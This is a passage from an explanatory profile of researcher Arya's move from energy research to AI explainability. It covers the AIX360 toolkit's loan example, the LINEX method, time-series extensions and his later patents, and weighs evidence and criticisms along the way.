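The ledger stores only a record of who did what, not the data or the model, and participants can use that record to settle disputes. The hospital gives each portion to more than one cloud company to make it harder for a company to claim payment for training it never did.

The researchers report that the system can train up to 70 models a second with 12 computers running the ledger, and about 30 with 24. This drop when the number of computers doubles casts some doubt on the claim that the system scales well. The figures also measure only how fast the ledger records the steps, since the computers running it don't train the models. Training an encrypted model is much slower than ordinary training, and the paper leaves the choice of encryption method open. Each cloud company can still read the records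 in its own portion, which may not be private enough for a hospital.

### When and why he changed field

Arya moved from energy to AI gradually. He was already using machine learning in his energy research by 2015, when he co-wrote the paper on using it to infer phases. In 2016 and 2017 he published energy papers at three AI conferences, AAAI, ICAPS and IJCAI, on subjects such as electricity pricing and the sunlight available to solar panels. The preprint on model copying came out in November 2017, but all seven of his conference papers that year were about energy, as were four of the five in 2018. His last energy paper in dblp, on managing energy in buildings, dates from 2019, the same year as the marketplace paper and AI Explainability 360.

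His colleagues changed when his subject did. Mehta, who first appears among his co-authors in 2017, worked with him on model copying, marketplaces and a method for rewriting text in another style, but on none of his energy papers. Neither Arya nor IBM appears to have explained the move to AI publicly. The RBCDSAI biography lists both machine learning and smart grids among his research areas but doesn't explain the change.

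## Explaining AI models to different people

By 2019 researchers had published many methods for explaining machine learning models, and people who needed an explanation could easily struggle to choose one. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) argued that no single method could serve everyone. For example, a doctor may want to see earlier patients with the same diagnosis, while a developer may want to find cases where the model is unsure. The paper introduced AI Explainability 360 (AIX360), a toolkit of eight methods with questions to help people choose among them.

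### One loan model, three explanations

In the paper's main example, a bank uses a complex model to recommend approving or refusing loans, and wants to keep using it. A loan officer wants to check the recommendation to approve Alice. Bob, whose application failed, wants to know why and what he could change. An executive wants assurance that the recommendations are generally reasonable.

The first questions are whether the person wants a fixed explanation or a dialogue (AIX360 offered only fixed ones), and whether the thing to explain is the data or the model. All three people want a fixed explanation of the model. The next question separates them. The officer and Bob need a local explanation, which covers one prediction, and the executive needs a global one, which covers the whole model. Because the bank already has its model, all three then choose a post-hoc explanation, which a separate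 method produces after training. The last question is what form it should take:

| Person | Local or global | Form | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Local | Examples | ProtoDash | Past applicants similar to Alice |
| Bob | Local | Features | Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) | Changes that would reverse the decision |
| Executive | Global | Simpler model | ProfWeight | A readable model of the whole |

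ProtoDash picks a few past cases that resemble the new one and gives each a weight. AIX360 then scores how closely each feature matches, using exp(−difference / standard deviation). An identical income scores 1, and an income two standard deviations away scores 0.14. The toolkit's online demonstration shows why a loan officer should look at the weights. It compares a customer called Robert with three people who defaulted, whose similarity to him is 0.690, 0.114 and 0.108. The last of them, Franklin, was using 85% of his available revolving credit and Robert only 21%, so Franklin's default is weak evidence about Robert.

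CEM looks for the smallest part of Bob's profile that would be enough for the same refusal, and the smallest change that would lead to a different decision. The second is more useful to him, though he may not be able to act on it, for example if he needs a longer credit history and can only wait.

ProfWeight uses a neural network to weight each training example, then retrains a simple model on the weighted examples. The executive could also use Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation (BRCG), which learns a short list of rules, and train it on the complex model's recommendations. Either way, the executive reads a simpler model in place of the bank's. If the rules agree with the bank's model on 90% of applications, they misdescribe it on the other 10%.

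Another method, Teaching Explanations for Decisions, learns from explanations that experts have written for past cases, so the officer could get reasons in the terms the bank uses. Few datasets contain such explanations, so the researchers made one with 10,000 fictional employees and 25 rules for who might resign. It demonstrates how to use the method but does not test how well the method works on reasons written by real managers.

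AIX360 also included two measures of an explanation's quality. One, called faithfulness, replaces each feature in turn with a neutral value and records how confident the model remains. Suppose an explanation gives three features importances of 3, 2 and 1, and the model's confidence falls to 50%, 70% and 80% when they are replaced in turn. The correlation between importance and remaining confidence is −0.98. Faithfulness reverses the sign, so this explanation scores 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. The researchers treated such scores as a substitute for human judgement, which they considered the better test.

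Arya and his colleagues compared AIX360 with eight other toolkits and found that only AIX360 covered all six categories, though they had chosen the categories themselves. The first version lacked LIME and SHAP, two of the most popular explanation methods. Version 0.2.0 added both, according to the release notes in Trusted-AI's *Releases*.

### Arya's part in the toolkit

Arya is listed first among the twenty authors because their names are in alphabetical order. Amit Dhurandhar, of IBM's research centre in New York state, has a better claim to leadership, since he co-led the toolkit's creation, according to his biography on the RBCDSAI website. Arya's biography on the same page does not mention him leading the work.

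Arya also did not co-write the original paper on any of the eight methods, according to the reference list in Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2022), *AI Explainability 360*. Dhurandhar co-wrote five of them. Arya's contribution is easier to see in the software. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Trusted-AI / AIX360 issue stats*, a 2025 count of activity on the code, lists him and Dennis Wei as the project's maintainers, the people who review and accept changes. Arya had proposed seven of the 54 sets of changes, excluding automated updates, which was the second-highest number of any contributor. These counts leave out any code that the team wrote before the release or added directly, so they don't show how much of the original toolkit he built.

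He and Dhurandhar also made a 35-minute video introducing AIX360, dated 5 September 2019 on PyPI's *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0* page. In about 2023, he and Suparna Bhattacharya led a session on explainability for the Trusted AI Committee of LF AI & Data, the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts AIX360.

Arya doesn't appear to have published views of his own on AI risk or regulation. The closest is a passage in *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022), which he wrote with Dhurandhar, Ahuja and a third colleague. They expected new laws to require explanations when software flags online content, and wrote that Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, already requires automated systems to explain decisions that affect people. But Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017, in a paper the AIX360 team cites, that the GDPR contains no right to such explanations.

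### Evidence from the first two years

The twenty authors reviewed the toolkit's effects in 2021. In one case, the IT division of a large company used a model to sort customer complaints into a few hundred categories. The model was right almost 95% of the time, but staff distrusted it because they couldn't see why it made mistakes. Experts judged about 80% of CEM's explanations of misclassified complaints to be reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier approach similar to LIME. Arya and colleagues don't report how many experts there were or whether they knew which method had produced each explanation. An explanation that seems reasonable may also be wrong about how the model reached its answer, which would lead people to trust the model more than they should.

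In another case, a chip manufacturer wanted to predict quality during etching with a small decision tree that its engineers could read. ProfWeight raised the tree's accuracy by about 13%. The tree highlighted certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. An engineer controlled some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. This result is more convincing than an opinion about an explanation because someone acted on the explanation and measured what happened. But nobody compared it with a production line that kept its old settings, so other changes at the factory could explain some or all of the gain.

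The best-controlled result came from a competition run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. The IBM entrants used BRCG to produce two rules, each with three conditions, that predicted whether people would repay a home-equity loan. The rules were 72% accurate, and the best model of any kind reached about 74%. FICO showed data scientists the explanations without the predictions and asked them to work out what each model would predict. Their accuracy made up 70% of the score and their speed 30%. The IBM entry came first, though FICO didn't publish the scores. The test suited short rules, which a person can apply by hand. The competition also took place in 2018, a year before AIX360 came out, so the result is evidence for BRCG more than for the toolkit.

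In the two company cases, people outside a research laboratory used these methods and found them helpful. The cases don't show how often that happens, because the toolkit's own authors chose them and included no failures. People had downloaded the package about 26,000 times by September 2021, but that figure doesn't show whether anyone understood a model better.

The team also taught the methods to data scientists at a large financial institution and answered questions from a financial regulator. The regulator's staff were reconsidering their rules on explanations, which often kept lenders from using more accurate models. They hoped that some of AIX360's methods could support new rules.

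### The case for simpler models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued since 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models rather than explanations of complex ones. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she said that data on loans, criminal risk and many health problems are too noisy to support a complex model. If two loan applicants have identical files and only one repays, no model can be right about both. The more often this happens, the less a complex model can gain from its extra detail. Rudin and her colleagues have proved that, under general conditions, simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy.

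Her view comes partly from using machine learning to help Con Edison decide what to repair in New York's power grid. The records she used were as unreliable as those Arya's group dealt with. A complex model recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the company's engineers could read them and point out errors in the data, and the predictions became more accurate than any the complex models had made.

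AIX360 partly addresses this because it contains both kinds of method. A bank can train BRCG directly on past loans and use the resulting rules to make decisions, with no complex model to explain. But none of the paper's questions is about whether a bank should replace its existing model. They start from that model and lead to a post-hoc method. Arya and his colleagues use "explainable" and "interpretable" almost interchangeably, though they mention in a footnote that some scholars distinguish sharply between the two kinds of model.

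The FICO result supports Rudin. Two readable rules came within about two percentage points of the best model's accuracy, or roughly 200 extra mistakes in 10,000 applications. They would serve all three people in the loan example fairly well. The officer could check Alice against them, Bob could see which condition he failed, and the executive could read the whole model in a minute. For problems this simple, one explanation may fit nearly everyone. The argument for several methods is stronger for photographs or long documents, because short rules about individual pixels or words are hard to write.

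### Explanations that hold for similar cases

Arya's next work on explanation dealt with a weakness in LIME. To explain one prediction, LIME creates many slightly altered copies of the case, gets the model's output for each and fits a simple linear model to the results. The weights in the linear model show how much each feature matters. But the alterations are random, so two almost identical people can get very different explanations. For example, a bank might advise one applicant to raise their salary and a very similar applicant to lower it.

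Dhurandhar and colleagues proposed a method called Locally Invariant Explanations, or LINEX. It starts with the same kind of altered copies, draws two random samples from them and compares the weights that each sample supports. With two samples, there are two rules:

- If the samples disagree about whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, its weight is zero.
- If they agree on the direction, LINEX uses the smaller weight.

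| Feature | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Average | LINEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +5 | +3 | +4 | +3 |
| Age | +2 | −1 | +0.5 | 0 |

LIME would give something close to the average, which for age suggests a small positive effect that one of the samples contradicts.

LINEX gets these results from a game between the samples. Each sample controls one part of a feature's weight, within a fixed limit, and the two parts add up to the final weight. Suppose each part must stay between −10 and +10. For income, sample 1 keeps raising its part to bring the total to 5, and sample 2 keeps lowering its part to bring it to 3. Sample 1 reaches its limit of +10, sample 2 settles at −7, and the total is 3. For age, sample 1 is also at +10, so sample 2 would need −11 to bring the total to −1. It can only go down to −10, so the total is zero. The researchers proved that the game always ends this way for two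 samples if the features vary independently in the altered copies and the method's other limit, on the total size of the weights, is loose enough.

They tested LINEX on five datasets, which covered flowers, medical spending, clothing images, photographs and film reviews. It did better than the competing methods in 21 of 40 comparisons and worse in five. The clearest gain was in consistency. On the flower data, the weights for neighbouring flowers differed by an average of 0.319 with LIME and 0.044 with LINEX. Averaging several runs of LIME reduced the difference only to 0.143.

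LINEX was sometimes less accurate about the model it was explaining. On the clothing images, its linear model missed the complex model's output by 0.100 on average, compared with 0.001 for a rival method, MeLIME. LINEX can also hide information a person might want. If the model really does reverse direction near that person's case, LINEX hides the reversal by setting the weight to zero.

The researchers also tried LINEX on a financial institution's model for detecting fraudulent invoices. Experts thought its explanations made sense for 913 of 1,000 invoices, especially in whether each feature raised or lowered the suspicion of fraud. For example, invoices from countries with a low score on a risk index should look more suspicious. LINEX usually showed this, while LIME often showed the opposite. The paper doesn't report how many of LIME's explanations made sense to the experts. Experts who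 judge explanations by their existing beliefs may also reject a correct one when the model has learned something strange.

The preprint appeared in January 2022 and the final version at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Arya was the last of four authors. The paper credits Dhurandhar and Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy with equal contributions but doesn't describe Arya's role.

### Measurements over time

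Arya published two papers on time series in 2023. One, written with Giridhar Ganapavarapu and six others, presented an extension of AIX360 for time series data and industrial uses.

Ordinary explanation methods often change one input and leave the rest alone. This works badly for hourly temperatures, because a single hour at 40°C in the middle of a cool night would never occur in real data. TSICE, one of the toolkit's new methods, changes a whole stretch of readings together while keeping their usual relationship, and shows how the forecast responds. Another, TSLime, adapts LIME by fitting its linear model to altered versions of the series. A third, TSSaliency, starts from a flat line at the series' average level and gradually turns it into the real series. It adds up the model's sensitivity to each reading along the way to show when the important readings occurred.

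### The toolkit and Arya's work since 2023

These methods came out in version 0.3.0, which Safety CLI, a software security service, dates to 31 July 2023 and lists as the latest release. Development has since slowed, though the team added a 2024 method for checking how far from a given case its explanation remains valid, and outside contributors were still proposing changes in early 2025. Ecosyste.ms counted only four proposed changes in a year and listed no active maintainers. Interest has continued, however, with the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked the project rising from 923 in September 2021 to 1,810 in May 2026, according to SourcePulse's *AIX360 by Trusted-AI*.

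The toolkit's age makes the loan example harder to try. PyPI lists Python 3.10 for ProtoDash, the method used for the officer, but Python 3.6 for CEM and ProfWeight, the methods used for Bob and the executive, so a user would need two separate installations to produce all three explanations. Python's developers stopped supporting version 3.6 in December 2021.

IBM has built a newer toolkit, *ICX360*, which identifies the parts of a prompt that mattered most to a language model's response (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025). One of its methods extends LIME and SHAP to long texts, where each query takes a lot of computation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, found that this method could explain summaries and answers more faithfully than the alternatives, including the language models' own accounts of their reasoning. ICX360's nine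 authors include three of AIX360's twenty, Wei, Ronny Luss and Pin-Yu Chen, as well as Ramamurthy from the LINEX paper. Arya is not among them, and there is no evidence that he works on these tools, though he may have helped without being listed as an author.

His own research since 2023 is hard to follow because dblp listed no later papers as of September 2024, and most of the other evidence comes from patents. Besides the patent on colluding users, Trea lists three granted between June 2024 and May 2025. They cover separating trends from seasonal patterns, modeling geographical data, and generating test cases. Applications published in 2024 cover LINEX, filling gaps in faulty data, and explaining multimodal AI, which combines inputs such as text and images. The multimodal application is the closest to today's language models, but it probably reflects work from early 2023 or before, because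 the US patent office normally publishes applications about 18 months after the first filing.
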